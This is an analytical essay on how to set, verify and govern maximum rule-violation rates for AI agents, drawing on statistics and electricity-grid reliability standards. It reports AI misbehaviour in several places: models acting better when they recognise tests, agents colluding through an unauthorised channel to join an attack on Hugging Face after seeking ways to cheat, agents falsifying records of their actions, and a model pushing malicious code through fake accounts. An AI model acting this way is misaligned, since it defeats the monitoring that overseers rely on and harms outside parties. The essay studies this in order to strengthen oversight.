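Cost records should also stay useful longer than failure rates. A new model may break rules less often, but rebuilding a database costs about the same whichever model deleted it. The records will go out of date sooner if companies give agents access to more valuable systems, so each record should describe what the agent could access as well as what it damaged. Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions, because an agent that sets its own goals has no comparable history. To price such an agent's errors, a company would first have to narrow what the agent is allowed to do.

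## Whether a violation rate can be known well enough

A company can enforce a limit on violations only if it can tell whether its agent meets the limit. Stricter limits take more evidence to check, and a simple formula gives the amount.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability p on each action, independently of every other action. The chance of n actions in a row without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run is unlikely if p is high, so testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

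(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no violations in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 3/n, because an agent with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of that length. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes 300,000 trials without a violation, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000,000 takes 30 million. The table shows how long the account agent, which takes 1,000,000 consequential actions a year, would need to complete these trials.

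| Violation rate to support | Clean actions needed | One agent | 1,000 such agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 day | 2 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 11 days | 16 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 16 weeks | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3 years | 26 hours |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 30 years | 11 days |

If the company replaces the model every six months, a single agent takes 500,000 actions per model. Even if none of those actions were violations, the company could show only that the violation rate is below about 1 in 167,000.

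Each violation during the test increases the number of actions needed. With one violation, the upper limit on the violation rate rises to 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 474,000 actions to support a limit of 1 in 100,000. With three violations, the tester needs about 775,000.

An agent also has to be much safer than the target to pass reliably. An agent whose violation rate is exactly the target of one in 100,000 actions has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 actions without a violation, while one that is ten times safer has a 74% chance.

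Someone must also check that each action was clean. If each check costs $1, proving a rate of 1 in 10,000,000 costs $30 million. In the earlier example, the safeguards that achieve that rate cost about $1.8 million a year, so proving the rate directly would cost more than 16 times as much as running them for a year.

### What the current measurements can support

High failure rates are easy to measure. Anthropic counted unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, which is enough to place the model's rate in that setting between about 11% and 35%.

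Low violation rates are harder to establish. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 for rule violations on 26 airline customer service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times, which gave 130 runs for each agent. By the rule of three, an agent with no violations in 130 runs could still have a violation rate of 2.3%. But five attempts at the same task are not independent. If each task is counted only once, an agent with no violations could still break a rule in one out of nine new tasks.

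The study used twelve measures of reliability, covering how consistent agents are, how well they cope with faults and rewording, whether their confidence predicts success, and how often and how badly they break rules. It was not meant to certify low rates. It measures consistency as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or never does, and 0.36 if the agent completes it four times out of five.

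Consistency improved little over the two years, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Agents' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. But on the web and file tasks, recent models were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures, and some were worse. A company relies on that ability if it sends only doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

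Company monitoring covers far more activity. Anthropic's published figure for Claude Opus 5, under 1 in 10,000 monitored completions, comes from real use, so chance variation in the count is a minor problem. The figure is still a thousand times higher than 1 in 10,000,000, and it counts only a few kinds of violation. Its main weakness is that it leaves out violations the monitor missed.

### When a clean trial counts for less

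The rule of three relies on assumptions that can each be false: that the trials resemble real use, that the agent stays the same, and that the tester notices every violation.

Rewording a task can affect an agent more than tool failures do. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail 20% of the time, and most models coped well. Performance varied much more between models when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. A thousand trials without a violation, all using one wording, may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent will handle the wordings that customers use. Tests can also contain errors. An earlier review had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and when the researchers dropped those tasks, nearly every agent's safety score improved.

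Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, point out that a reliability estimate holds only for the model, machine and kinds of input it was measured on. They recommend measuring again after each change. On a strict reading, the count of clean trials restarts at zero after every model update. A company might reasonably give the old record some weight after a minor update, but there is no established method for deciding how much.

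An agent's violation rate is not fixed if attackers can choose its inputs. Suppose an agent fails on one in a million of the inputs it receives in ordinary use. An attacker who finds one of those inputs can send it repeatedly to every copy of the agent, and the agent will fail on 100% of those requests. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, so their results do not apply to this case.

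If a monitor catches only a share d of violations, the upper limit on the violation rate after n apparently clean actions rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). A tester whose monitor catches half of violations therefore needs 600,000 apparently clean actions to support a limit of 1 in 100,000. In most cases nobody knows d. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for unauthorised access to outside systems, an automatic filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The search found all four incidents that the company already knew about. With so few known incidents, this result shows with 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents, and even that figure is less reliable because the four were not a random sample.

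False alarms are also a problem. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 clean action in 10,000, a test of 30 million actions produces about 3,000 false alarms. An agent that exactly meets a target of 1 violation in 10,000,000 actions would produce about three real violations in the same test, and a tired reviewer could easily dismiss one as a false alarm.

The hardest case is an agent that behaves better when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests as tests and never breaks a rule in them, but behaves as it would in real use in the other 10%. Its violation rate in real use is then ten times its measured rate. If it recognises every test, its measured rate will be zero whatever its real rate is, and more testing won't change that.

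This has already become a practical dispute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested, and a lower violation count is consistent with either explanation.

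Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives several reasons to believe that its models have no severe hidden misalignment, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. One limitation listed in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken several of these reasons at once.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's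 methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggests.

The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Its conclusion still matters for setting a target, because limited ability will stop being a reason for confidence as models improve, and it doesn't give a company a number to compare with a limit.

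### Failures that come together

Wrongly assuming that failures are independent causes the largest errors. The eleven-plant grid from the history of "one day in ten years" runs short on one day in 24 years if its plants fail independently. But if one day in 1,000 is so cold that each plant has a 40% chance of being out, instead of the usual 5%, shortages come more than once every five years, even though the average outage rate rises only from 5% to 5.04%.

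Spare capacity also loses most of its value. Adding a twelfth plant would lengthen the interval from 24 years to almost 250 if outages were independent, but only from about five years to eight with the cold days included.

Texas had such a cold spell in February 2021. A joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator and NERC found that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable for more than two days, equal to nearly half of the state's record winter demand. The operator cut off up to 20,000 megawatts of demand to save the rest of the grid. Frozen equipment and fuel problems, mostly in the gas supply, caused about three-quarters of the outages across the affected region. Some of the cuts also took power away from gas facilities that supplied the power stations, causing further failures.

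OpenAI's agents also had a common-cause failure in July 2026. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared system, and about 700 of those later joined an attack on Hugging Face. If each of the 1,200 had independently had a 5% chance of joining, about 60 would have been expected to take part, and the chance of 100 or more doing so would have been less than one in a million.

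The agents' behavior had several shared causes. They used the same software system, and many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. Most of the activity also came from a single internal model, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The 58% that joined is a share of the agents that had already found the shared system, often while looking for a way to cheat, so it should not be read as the model's general violation rate. 700 agents is at most a few per cent of all those launched.

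The two events differ in how the failures spread. Cold weather hit the Texas plants, and most would have failed whatever their neighbours did. The agents recruited and helped one another, and METR found that together they reached stages of the work that none could have reached alone. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this cooperation. The agents' failures are closer to a grid blackout, in which one failure triggers the next, than to the shortages that reliability targets cover.

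A fleet of 1,000 account agents can collect 30 million clean actions in 11 days. But if the danger is an event that strikes the whole fleet, such as a bad update, each day counts as one trial, and 11 clean days show only that the daily chance of such an event is below about 24%. One incident is also weak evidence of how often to expect the next. A single event in a year is consistent with a true average of anywhere from one in 40 years to between five and six a year.

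Anthropic's four cases of unauthorised access all came from tests built by one outside partner, in which a configuration error left Claude connected to the internet. They are therefore better evidence of that error than of four separate failures by the model.

Safeguards can share causes too. Suppose an agent's action must pass two checks, each of which misses 1 violation in 1,000. If the checks are independent, both miss 1 in a million. If 5% of each check's misses have a cause that defeats the other as well, both miss about 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times worse. (Engineers call that 5% the beta factor.)

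The factor can be far higher when one model checks another of the same kind. Samani and Atkeson describe an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, planned how to rearrange blocks and then judged the plans. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans.

### What statistical guarantees cover

Some methods come with a proven limit on errors. The proofs are sound, but they hold only under certain conditions, and they do not make rare failures any easier to measure.

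Conformal calibration uses past cases with known answers to set a threshold for new ones. Samani and Atkeson give the example of KnowNo, a robot planner in which a language model proposes several actions for an instruction and scores each one. Suppose the designers accept a 10% error rate and have 99 example instructions. They set the threshold at the tenth lowest of the model's scores for the 99 correct actions. For a new instruction, the robot keeps every action that scores at least that much. The correct action will be among them at least 90% of the time. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user.

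The guarantee holds only if new instructions come from the same mix as the examples, so it no longer applies when the tasks change or an attacker chooses the input. It is also an average over all instructions. If deletions make up 1% of an agent's actions and the allowed error is 1%, the agent could get every deletion wrong and still stay within the limit.

Strict limits need as much data with this method as with any other. If the allowed error is 1 in 10,000,000, the method needs 9,999,999 examples before it can exclude any action. With fewer, the robot keeps all the options and always asks. Even with 9,999,999 examples, the limit is guaranteed only on average across the sets of examples the designers might have drawn. To be 95% confident that it holds for the set they did draw, they would need about three times as many examples, by the same rule of three.

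*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to predict an agent's violations. The researchers reduce each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. They then record the agent at work and count how often it moves from one combination of facts to another. In their example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 observed steps, or 17%. The monitor uses these frequencies to calculate the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, such as leaving the stove on unattended for too long. If that chance falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or warns it to reconsider.

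The table gives results for a simulated household robot run by GPT-4o mini.

| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent below a 50% chance of safety | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The monitor is a useful safeguard, especially the version that warns, but it provides little evidence of a low violation rate, since even the strictest setting left one unsafe outcome in 38. In driving simulations, the monitor warned of every violation, but with a threshold of 50% it also raised false alarms in 75% of safe cases.

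The formal guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence, the calculated chance of safety lies within a chosen margin of the true one. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that, for a margin of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, the household robot needs between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. The driving system needs between 185 and 1,016, under a weaker guarantee. Their experiments used 30 runs per scenario, so, as they acknowledge, the guarantee did not apply. A margin of ten points is also a million times larger than a rate of 1 in 10,000,000.

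Counting can also misestimate the probability of rare failures. The method used for driving gives a probability of zero to any change that never occurs in the records, which could be far too low. The household version avoids this by adding one imaginary observation to every possible change, but a failure that never occurred in 1,000 steps then gets a probability of roughly 1 in 1,000, which could be a large overestimate.

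The calculation also assumes that the future depends only on the facts in the current state. If an agent read a malicious message an hour ago and no fact records it, the monitor treats the agent as if it had never read the message. The guarantee covers errors in counting but not a poor choice of which facts to record.

These gaps are well known. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) list three unsolved problems for probabilistic guarantees: records that are not independent, conditions that drift after deployment, and agents that interact. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed power systems, vehicles, computing and communications in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* and found no field with safety guarantees that hold under changed conditions or attack.

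### How electricity planners show compliance

Grid planners cannot check their target of at most one shortage in ten years by waiting either. By the rule of three, confirming it would take 30 years without a shortage, and the grid would change completely in that time. They simulate the grid instead, and it complies if the simulated shortage rate meets the target.

That answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In the eleven-plant example, raising each plant's outage rate from 5% to 7% shortens the interval between shortages from 24 years to 5. Allowing for errors in the demand forecast has the same effect, and adding the cold days shortens the interval slightly more. A planner could defend any of these assumptions, but the grid meets a target of one day in ten years only if the planner makes none of them.

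Experience can show too late that an assumption was wrong. Before the 2021 storm, the Texas grid operator's worst-case scenario for the winter included less than half the outages that occurred.

Defenders of targets reasonably reply that a planner who must show compliance has to write down an outage rate, a forecast error and a weather record, assumptions the planner might otherwise have left unstated. Critics can then challenge each one, and when a storm proves the result wrong, engineers can find the faulty assumption and correct it.

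The same approach can make it practical to verify a very low violation rate for an agent. Suppose the account agent attempts a forbidden payment once in 1,000 actions, an approval check misses 1 attempt in 100, and the bank misses 1 in 100 of those that remain. Together these give a rate of one forbidden payment in 10,000,000 actions. Testing the three parts separately takes about 3,000, 300 and 300 trials without a failure, compared with 30 million for the whole system.

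The company has to test the bank's check using payments that got past the first check, because these are likely to be deceptive. If the bank misses half of them, the true rate is 1 in 200,000.

Such a model also makes predictions the company can check within a year. At 1,000,000 actions, it predicts about 1,000 attempts, of which about ten get past the approval check. If 40 get past, the model is wrong, even if no forbidden payment has gone through. Checking these predictions answers the complaint that a company can choose whatever assumptions produce a pass, but only for causes the model includes, not for those nobody thought of. For example, a model of isolated agents would have left out messages between them.

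### The rates within reach

For a common and easily visible violation, such as a wrong refund, a single company can verify a rate of about 1 in 100,000 in four months if it checks the actions reliably and does not change the model. An operator with a thousand similar agents can verify a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 with little more than a day's worth of violation-free actions, though it should spread them over many weeks to catch changing conditions. Only operators of very large fleets with almost perfect detection can verify a rate of 1 in 10,000,000. Nobody can verify rates this low today for fleet-wide failures, determined attackers or agents that recognise tests.

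Better detection would help most, because collecting more data makes the count more precise but doesn't correct for any violations the monitor misses. A company can plant known violations in its records and see how many the monitor finds. If the monitor finds all 300 of 300 planted violations, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, provided the planted cases resemble real ones. The monitor should also work from records that the agent cannot alter. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined from the Hugging Face incident, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, although only as small tests.

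People should keep checking a random sample of actions even when an agent seems safe. Samani and Atkeson warn that a system that stops checking once results look good will not detect a later decline.

Testing under harsh conditions reduces the number of trials needed to study rare failures. Suppose an agent meets a malicious web page once in 10,000 actions. If it handles 30,000 such pages without a violation, its failure rate on them is below 1 in 10,000, so these pages cause at most 1 violation per 100 million actions. Showing this through ordinary use would take 300 million actions without a violation. The calculation depends on knowing how often malicious pages turn up, and on attackers not inventing more effective ones.

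Near misses are worth counting for the same reason. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. Companies could also pool their records and release updates to their agents in stages, so that a bad update reaches only a few agents at first.

For the strictest limits, it may be easier to verify a safeguard than the agent. In the experiment with blocks, only 40 of GPT-4's first 100 plans were valid. But a separate program could check every plan against the rules, so the robot would carry out only valid ones, however often GPT-4 was wrong. A payment cap works the same way. Engineers can inspect, line by line, a short program that rejects any transfer above $100,000, and its track record still applies when the company changes the model. This approach works only for rules that a program can check, which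 excludes rules like "never mislead a customer".

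## Who should set the number, and when it should change

People who agree on how to measure a violation rate can still disagree about the limit. A company that deploys an agent, the customers who pay for it and the outsiders it could harm may each prefer a different limit. Texas recently had a long public argument of this kind about its electricity supply, and the state's regulator had to choose between the sides.

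### The Texas rulemaking

Until 2024, nobody had to keep the Texas grid at any particular level of reliability. The board of ERCOT, the grid operator, had approved a reserve margin of 13.75%, but Rickerson, an ERCOT vice president, noted in a filing that no regulation required anyone to maintain it. After the winter storm of February 2021, the state legislature ordered the Public Utility Commission of Texas to set reliability requirements and let it choose the number.

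The commission first asked for advice on what to measure. *Economic considerations for setting reliability standards for the wholesale power market* (Frayer, Chung and colleagues, 2023) recommended combining expected unserved energy with a measure of the worst cases, and choosing the limit by comparing the cost of outages with the cost of preventing them. ERCOT (2024) carried out a four-phase study. The commission published a proposal for comment in June 2024 and adopted a revised version on 29 August.

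The Public Utility Commission of Texas' final rule, *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region*, sets three limits. The grid complies only if it meets all three in a computer simulation.

| What the rule limits | Limit | Share of simulations that may exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| How often shortages happen | 0.1 a year on average | Does not apply to an average |
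| How long a shortage lasts | Less than 12 hours | 1% |
| How much demand ERCOT cuts off at once | Less than it can safely rotate among customers | 1% |

The size limit lets the operator rotate the cuts. If the operator has to disconnect too much demand at once, there are not enough other customers to take a turn, and some people stay without power until the shortage ends. This is why many Texan homes lost power for days in 2021.

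Each simulation represents one possible year, so the final rule's 1% tolerance allows a shortage too large to manage with rotating outages in one year in 100. The commission had proposed 0.25% for this size limit, or one year in 400. If no year had more than one shortage, the first limit would allow shortages in 10% of years. One in ten shortages could then be that large under the final rule, compared with one in 40 under the proposal.

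Potomac Economics, the independent market monitor, objected to the type of standard. It wanted the commission to derive the target from expected unserved energy and the value of lost load, so that customers would not pay more to avoid a shortage than the shortage would cost them. A group of Texas cities objected that the size limit was too strict, calculating that it amounted to 0.037 shortages a year, or one in 27 years. Preventing the largest shortages takes so many extra plants that most smaller shortages are prevented too, so the familiar limit of one shortage in ten years would have had no effect.

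The cities' figure fits the market monitor's warning that the additional limits could imply a value of lost load above $1 million per megawatt-hour. If shortages average 2.3 hours, as in the earlier model of the Texas grid, 0.037 shortages a year amount to about five minutes without power annually. At $105,000 a year for a megawatt of new capacity, the implied value is about $1.2 million per megawatt-hour.

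Other participants wanted a rule with no fixed numbers, which the commission could have adjusted more easily as it learned. But the commission wanted the market to know what it had to achieve, and described the rule as "setting a strong expectation for the market" in a statement that the American Public Power Association quotes. It kept three limits instead of one partly because, as ERCOT's *Reliability Standard* (2026) explains, knowing which limit the grid fails helps in choosing a remedy. Batteries that run for two hours might prevent many short shortages but would do little in a three-day winter storm.

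The cities got the looser tolerance they wanted. The market monitor did not get a cost-based target, but costs come into the rule later. If the grid fails the standard, ERCOT must explain why and propose changes to the market, with the expected cost of each. The market monitor reviews the proposals independently, the public has at least 30 days to comment, and the commission's staff weigh the costs against the benefits. The commission then decides whether to change anything, since a missed target does not trigger a change automatically.

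Arnett, writing from the cities' side in *Public Utility Commission Establishes the ERCOT Reliability Standard*, welcomes this as protection against inflated costs. It also helps explain how the commission could adopt a target several times stricter than customers' reported losses seem to justify. A strict target costs little if missing it only leads to a hearing. The difficult choice comes later, when someone has to pay for the plants needed to meet it. The market monitor has suggested that Texas would need a value of lost load of $300,000 per megawatt-hour to reach one shortage in ten years through electricity prices alone, according to a presentation on the market's history by ERCOT (2026). The current figure is $5,000. When the commission considered paying generators to be available in hours when supply is tight, many large industrial customers opposed the extra cost, as did the environmental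 group Sierra Club (2024).

### The first assessment

The rule required ERCOT to begin its first assessment in 2026 and to repeat it at least every three years. Each assessment covers the grid as it is and as ERCOT expects it to be three years later. In April 2026, ERCOT expected the first one to take the whole year.

The demand forecast soon became a problem. Data centre developers had asked to connect so much new equipment that ERCOT's standard method put potential demand at about 368 gigawatts, nearly five times the peak in May 2026. ERCOT (2026) reported in its June newsletter that few people involved considered this figure credible for planning. The commission told ERCOT to count only the most advanced projects, which delayed the assessment because ERCOT had not finished classifying them. By July, ERCOT (2026) planned to work out a new schedule and a revised list of assumptions with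 the commission's staff. In August, officials warned that a pause on new data centre connections could affect both the forecast and the assessment, Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*. Two years after adopting the standard, Texas still had no official finding on whether its grid met it.

By then, the people who had argued about the target were arguing about the assumptions. ERCOT (2026) summarised comments from 15 parties. Its earlier assessments had assumed that the state's weather-protection rules for power stations prevent 85% of weather-related breakdowns, but ERCOT now proposed assuming that the protection works less well in extreme temperatures. Seven of the 12 parties that answered disagreed, several citing experience in a recent winter storm, and a few suggested raising the figure to as much as 95%. At 95%, the model would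 include five of every 100 weather-related breakdowns expected without the rules, instead of 15. Ten parties also wanted ERCOT to assume more new power stations by 2029.

Both changes would make the simulated grid more reliable without anyone building or repairing anything. They may still be correct, and one commenter asked ERCOT for a change that would make the simulated grid less reliable, which was to discount customers' promised emergency cuts in demand by up to half. But a party that loses the argument over a target can recover much of what it lost by changing the model's assumptions. A regulator that chooses a violation rate for agents therefore also needs a public procedure for choosing the test conditions.

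The size limit changed as well, although the rule's wording did not. In its 2024 study, ERCOT assumed it could safely rotate cuts of about 19,000 megawatts. For the 2026 assessment it proposed a limit about a quarter lower, 13,988 megawatts, based on information from the companies that run the transmission lines. The rule requires ERCOT to recalculate the figure every year. This keeps the limit tied to what customers would experience, but it also gives the transmission companies some influence over how strict the limit is.

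According to the market monitor, ERCOT has been buying more reserves than the grid needs. McDonald (2026), in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*, reports that reserves available from minute to minute averaged over 11,000 megawatts in 2025, compared with about 5,000 from 2016 to 2022. ERCOT argues that solar, wind and batteries create new risks that call for larger reserves. McDonald replies that tight conditions have become much rarer, and that ERCOT buys well beyond the point where more reserves make disconnections less likely. Large reserves also hold down electricity prices, which weakens the incentive to build new plants.

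Lawmakers also acted without waiting for the assessment when they ordered ERCOT in 2023 to create a new reserve of plants that can start on demand. The commission approved the reserve's design in July 2026. Several independent generators and cooperatives had voted against the design in ERCOT's technical committee, some because they wanted it to serve the broader reliability standard as well as daily operations. A formal target therefore guides only some of the decisions that determine how reliable the grid is.

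### Australia's two numbers

Australia has had a single standard since its eastern and southern states began trading electricity in a common market. Unserved energy in each region may average at most 0.002% of demand, or about 10.5 minutes a year per customer. The Reliability Panel, a group of industry and consumer representatives within the country's energy rule-making body, must review the standard every four years.

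In 2020, the country's energy ministers added an interim limit of 0.0006%, or about three minutes a year. They feared tight supplies in hot summers as old coal plants became less dependable, and wanted enough capacity for a one-in-ten-year summer. The original standard stayed in place, while the interim limit determines when the grid operator may buy emergency reserves and when electricity retailers must show that they have contracts for enough supply. The rule-making body later extended part of the interim limit from 2025 to 2028.

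The two numbers come from different kinds of authority. The panel balances the cost of plants against customers' losses, while ministers have to answer to voters for blackouts. Neither is obviously the wrong body to decide, but ministers have a reason to ask for more reliability than their voters would choose to pay for, because customers are less likely to notice the cost of a stricter limit in their bills than they are to notice a shortage.

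The panel's 2022 review considered a tougher kind of standard for the years after 2028. Frayer and colleagues describe the proposed formula as

R = w × EUE + (1 − w) × CVaR

where w is the weight given to the ordinary average rather than to the worst years. The choice of w has a large effect. Suppose all shortages fall in the worst 5% of years. The CVaR for those years is then 20 times the ordinary average, and with w at 0.9, R is 2.9 times that average. If the limit on R stayed at 0.002%, average unserved energy would have to fall to about 0.0007%, almost as low as the ministers' interim limit. Engineers can calculate this effect, but they cannot determine from it how much weight customers want to give to bad years.

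The Australian Energy Council's *Reliability standard ain't broke* sets out the electricity industry's case against the change. Like Brown and colleagues' argument, it relies on rotating outages so that each group of customers loses power for only 30 to 60 minutes at a time. The council also criticises the grid operator's simpler proposal to ignore the best 90% of simulated years and apply the limit to the average of the rest. If nearly all shortages fall in the worst tenth of years, that proposal is ten times as strict as the existing standard.

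The council's argument holds only while the operator can keep rotating the cuts, and the Texas size limit protects that ability. The panel decided in 2024 to keep the existing form of the standard. It had years to examine the proposal before any change was due, whereas the Texas commission was carrying out a law passed after a disaster.

### What exists for AI

No public body has set a maximum violation rate for AI agents in general. The closest official rules let companies write their own criteria.

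The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter must decide in advance how it will judge whether systemic risks are acceptable. These are large-scale harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or humans losing control of a model. The company normally defines measurable risk tiers based mainly on what its model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

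The code sets no maximum probability of harm. The developer writes the criteria and applies them, then explains its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This is more demanding than publishing a voluntary framework, because a regulator can question the reasoning, but the developer still chooses the limit alone. The code also hardly covers everyday failures, since an agent's wrongful deletion of a few thousand customer records, for example, would not normally count as a systemic risk.

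In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, voluntarily committed to the White House to test new systems before release, partly with independent experts. They did not commit to a limit on how often a system may fail.

An outside tester or auditor can check whether a company follows its own policy, but needs a standard to judge whether the policy is strict enough. Even a standard for internal controls might require an approval check on payments but not limit how many forbidden payments the check may miss. Who selects and pays the auditor also matters, because an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to accept its assumptions.

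### Who could decide for agents

Developers know most about how their models fail, and only they can test a model before anyone else uses it. They know much less about the harm each failure would do. Suppose a violation costs $2,000 at one company using a model and $200,000 at another. If the companies are otherwise alike, the violation rate that minimizes total cost is 100 times lower at the second, so no single number from the developer could suit both. A developer is better placed to limit failures that would affect all its customers at once, such as those caused by a bad update. But delaying a release to meet its own limit would cost it sales.

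The company that deploys an agent knows how the agent will be used and can estimate the loss per violation. It is the natural choice to set the acceptable failure rate when it bears that loss itself, as with an agent that tidies its internal files. When outsiders bear most of the loss, the company has a reason to set the rate too high, as the earlier example showed.

Insurers could correct some of this by charging more for riskier agents. Their money is at stake, so they have more reason than most experts to estimate the risk accurately. But an insurer considers only the claims it expects to pay, so it has no reason to lower a limit for harms that victims cannot trace or that the policy excludes. It can also withdraw its cover at the next renewal.

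Standards bodies are well suited to defining the terms. Texas and its neighbours spent years working from different readings of "one day in ten years", and a common definition of a violation would prevent the same problem with agents. Standards bodies have a weaker claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, because their committees usually consist largely of people whose employers will have to meet the standard. Those firms have the expertise and can pay for the time. IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, leaves the tolerable level of risk to its users.

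Regulators can hear from all sides and must normally give reasons, as the Texas commission did. But they can depend too heavily on the industry's figures, and they may be blamed more for a visible disaster than for years of excessive cost. Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide what risks to impose on people who haven't agreed to them. But they are poor at choosing exact numbers, seldom revisit them, and tend to act just after something has gone wrong.

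Experts can work out what a limit would cost and whether an agent could meet it, but their training does not qualify them to decide how much risk a stranger should bear for someone else's benefit. Markets are a good way to decide this when the people at risk can choose. If a bank offers cheaper accounts handled by an agent and more expensive ones handled by staff, its customers' choices are good evidence of how much risk they will tolerate, provided they understand the difference. Someone whose records are deleted by the agent of a company they don't know has made no such choice, so only people who answer to the public can accept the risk on that person's behalf.

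Texas divided the work among four bodies, and part of that arrangement could be used for AI agents. The legislature required a standard, the commission chose the number after public comment, the grid operator runs the tests, and an independent monitor reviews any remedies. For agents, a legislature could name the harms that need a public limit, such as deaths and large losses to outsiders, and a regulator would set those limits. Each deployer would choose its own number for everything else, using test results that developers had to supply. An auditor whom the company did not choose would check the results.

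The main objection is that this would be too slow. Texas took three years after passing a law to set a number, and two years later it had not completed an assessment. A company that replaces its model every six months would go through ten models in those five years. Thousands of companies also use agents in different ways, so a regulator could never hold a hearing on each use.

The objection is decisive against a regulator that tries to approve a separate violation rate for every model, but it has less force if the regulator limits the harm and lets the deployer convert that limit into a rate. Suppose the account agent serves 500,000 customers, and a regulator allows expected losses of 40 cents per customer per year, or $200,000 in total. At $20,000 per violation, the agent may commit ten violations a year, or 1 in 100,000 actions. If the company then gives the agent control of larger payments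 and the average loss per violation rises to $60,000, the same limit allows only 1 violation in 300,000 actions. The rate would change without a new hearing, but the regulator would need someone to check the company's estimate of the average loss, because a low estimate would permit more violations. It would also need a separate limit to stop a few customers from bearing ruinous losses.

### Fixed dates and triggers

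Frayer and colleagues make a similar distinction for the grid. They would recalculate how much capacity Texas needs with each new demand forecast, but review the reliability standard itself only every three to five years. Even then, they would change it only for a material benefit, because investors need some stability.

The company running the account agent can estimate what it loses by keeping an outdated limit. The agent's yearly price of a proportional improvement in safety is $200,000, and the violation rate with the lowest total cost is 1 in 100,000 when each violation costs $20,000. Keeping that rate would cost about $5,400 a year more than switching to the new best one if the loss per violation rose to $25,000, and about $180,000 a year more if it rose to $60,000. If changing the limit costs $50,000, because the company has to retrain reviewers and rewrite contracts, the change would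 take more than nine years to pay for itself in the first case and just over three months in the second.

With a fixed review date, nobody has to prove that something is wrong before the limit is reconsidered. This matters most when a limit is too strict, because nobody reports the useful work it prevented, whereas an agent that deletes a database attracts attention. The Texas market monitor found evidence of excessive reserves by examining years of ordinary operation, in which no single event would have prompted a review.

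The disadvantage of fixed review dates is that a lot can happen between them. With a review every three years, as in Texas, the account agent would go through six models before anyone reconsidered its limit. A serious incident, a new model or a new permission can trigger an earlier review, but each calls for a different response.

A new model is mainly a reason to repeat the tests. The harm from a violation stays much the same, so the acceptable level of harm need not change. A new permission can change the harm a violation does, so an agent that moves from drafting refunds to issuing them needs a new calculation even if its model is the same. Much cheaper safeguards are also a reason to reconsider the number. If the price of a proportional improvement halved to $100,000, the account agent's cheapest rate would fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000.

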